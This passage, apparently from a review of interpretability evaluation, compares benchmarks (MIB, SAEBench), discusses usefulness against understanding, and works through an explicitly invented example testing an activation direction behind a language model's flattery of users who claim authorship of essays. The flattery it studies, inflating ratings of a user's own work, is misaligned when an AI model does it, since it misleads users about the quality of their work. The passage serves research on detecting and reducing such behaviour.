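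The three proposals have much in common, including interventions, checks on unrelated behaviour and tests on new inputs, but this agreement is not independent because Barez co-wrote all three. They differ mainly in their criteria for success. A correct account of how a tiny network adds numbers could meet Lee and colleagues' criteria without helping anyone make a decision. A steering vector that works better than prompting could be very useful to a company even if nobody can explain why it works.

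### Whether one test can serve many purposes

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to identify methods that are best regardless of the application. Bhalla and colleagues also compared methods built for different aims, and treated intervention as a goal common to all of them. They argued that changing something a method identifies as important inside a model should have a predictable effect on the output.

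There are good reasons to want general tests. When each paper uses its own data and metric, researchers can choose ones that suit their method. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a matrix of methods and real tasks, but admitted that testing every method on every task would be very expensive. Orgad and colleagues emphasise applications, but they also credit shared benchmarks with helping the rest of machine learning mature as it moved from simple tasks to realistic ones.

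But a shared test still has to measure something specific, which may not suit every purpose. For example, choosing a monitor doesn't require testing interventions, and even MIB needed two scores for circuits to cover different purposes.

Combining scores hides the choice of what to measure. Suppose one SAE scores 0.9 on reconstruction and 0.4 on removing a bias, and another scores 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights, the second scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. If reconstruction counts three times as much, the first scores higher, 0.775 to 0.75. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues chose not to give SAEBench a single combined score.

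It would probably work best for researchers to share models, data and rules but keep a separate score for each kind of claim. This would still prevent most cherry-picking, and it would let the person who knows what the method is for choose the score.

### Usefulness and understanding

A harder disagreement is whether interpretability research should have to prove useful. Orgad and colleagues cite Casper's 2023 argument that weak evaluation holds back practical tools. They also describe the "pragmatic" approach Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which researchers work on specific problems and get quick feedback from measurable stand-in tasks, instead of aiming only to reverse-engineer models.

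The case for this approach is that researchers can easily convince themselves of a wrong explanation, and the error is more likely to show if they have to use the explanation to repair a model. Comparing the repair with prompting also shows whether looking inside the model was worth the extra work.

Orgad and colleagues cite a reply from Bau, who argued in 2025 for curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful results. One of their own examples supports him. Researchers studying small transformers found induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Orgad and colleagues say this finding later influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model. A requirement to beat a practical baseline might have stopped that research.

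The requirement could also change which projects continue. Studying a model's internals usually takes more work than writing a prompt. If funders renew only the projects that beat prompting, they will select for higher scores on the chosen task, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. Pragmatic researchers may not intend this, but a rise in a practical score is much easier to recognise than an advance in understanding.

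Orgad and colleagues think that keeping track of usefulness would increase the field's impact, though they don't require every study to be useful immediately. They also think that successful applications are evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. ROME is a reason for caution about the second claim, because it can edit facts in layers where causal tracing did not locate them.

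Research without an application can still be tested. The claim about doctors in Spanish makes a definite prediction about new sentences, which can prove wrong whether or not anyone uses the claim to improve a translator. Researchers can therefore hold work on understanding to a strict standard without requiring it to beat prompting. There is still a dispute about how much effort to put into each kind of work, and the answer depends partly on how urgently people need practical tools.

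### Testing a direction for flattery

Suppose researchers find a direction in an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, and claim that it underlies the model's flattery of users. The example below shows how they might test this claim. **All of its figures are invented.**

The researchers collect 400 essays that teachers have graded out of 10. They ask the model to rate each essay twice, with prompts that differ only in whether the user says "I wrote this" or "A stranger wrote this". On average, the model gives 7.8 when the user claims the essay and 6.2 otherwise, a flattery gap of 1.6 points. For half of the essays, they record the activations in one layer at the last word of each prompt. They subtract the average for the "A stranger wrote this" prompts from the average for the "I wrote this" prompts, and call the result v. They use the other half of the essays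 for testing.

**Detection.** The researchers read v before the model answers and use it to predict which essays the model will rate at least two points above the teacher's grade. They include only prompts that say "I wrote this", since otherwise v could succeed just by recognising those words. The AUROC is 0.85. Weak essays leave more room for an inflated rating, so the baseline is a text classifier that reads only the essay and learns from the same examples. Its AUROC is 0.78.

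In the patching test, for each of the users' own essays, the researchers replace the value along v with its value from the matching stranger prompt. This reduces the gap from 1.6 to 1.0. In the three baselines, copying the whole activation at the same place reduces the gap to 0.6, patching a direction for positive tone reduces it to 1.5, and patching random directions leaves it unchanged. Patching v has a smaller effect than copying the whole activation, so it passes the check for exaggerated effects. But copying the whole activation still leaves a gap of 0.6, so some of the flattery must reach the output by another route.

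The researchers steer the model by subtracting v while it writes, at a strength they chose using the first half of the essays. This reduces the gap to 0.3 and lowers ratings of strangers' essays by only 0.1, so the model hasn't simply become harsher. Random directions of the same size have no effect. As a practical baseline, the researchers instead instruct the model to "Judge this as if a stranger had written it", which reduces the gap to 0.2. In 9% of cases, the steered model contradicts users who are right, up from 4% without steering. The rate stays at 4% with the instruction.

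**Prediction.** The researchers propose that the model inflates its rating when the user seems to have a personal stake in the work. Readers predict whether it will inflate its ratings of 200 new poems and business plans. With only a few sample ratings to go on, they get 70% right, which is the baseline. When they also see the explanation, they get 76% right, a normalised gain of (0.76 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.2.

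A rival explanation is that the model reacts to any user who says "I". The two explanations make different predictions for 40 of the new cases, including "My daughter wrote this" and "I copied this from a website". The first explanation predicts 31 of them correctly, and the rival predicts the other 9.

| Test | Conclusion allowed | Conclusion not allowed | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
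| Detection | v helps to identify essays the model will overrate, beyond what this text classifier can do | The model uses v to decide its rating | The text classifier does as well as v on new essays |
| Patching | This place in the model carries information that inflates ratings, and v is a plausible carrier of part of it | v is the model's own variable for flattery, or the only source of it | Copying the whole activation has no effect, or the direction for tone does as well as v |
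| Steering | Subtracting v reduces flattery about essays, with a side effect | Flattery normally comes from v, or steering is the best remedy | The gap stays the same on new essays, or random directions reduce it as much |
| Prediction | The explanation helps readers predict ratings of these kinds of text | The explanation describes the mechanism, or v carries the signal for personal stake | Readers do no better with the explanation, or the rival wins where the two disagree |

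Even four good results would not connect the explanation to v. To make that connection, the researchers would have to predict in advance that v is high for "My daughter wrote this" and low for "I copied this from a website", and that patching v reduces the inflated rating in the daughter's case. If v were high only when users said they had written the text themselves, the explanation could still predict the ratings well, but v could not be the signal it describes.

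How many of these tests are needed depends on the purpose. A company that only wants less flattery should use the instruction, which works slightly better than steering and has no measured side effect. An auditor who wants to flag inflated ratings needs the detection test and the rate of false alarms on real conversations. The researchers who made the original claim need the patching result and the linked predictions. They should also rebuild v from a different set of essays and reword the prompts, because a direction that works only with the original wording would be weak evidence about flattery in general.
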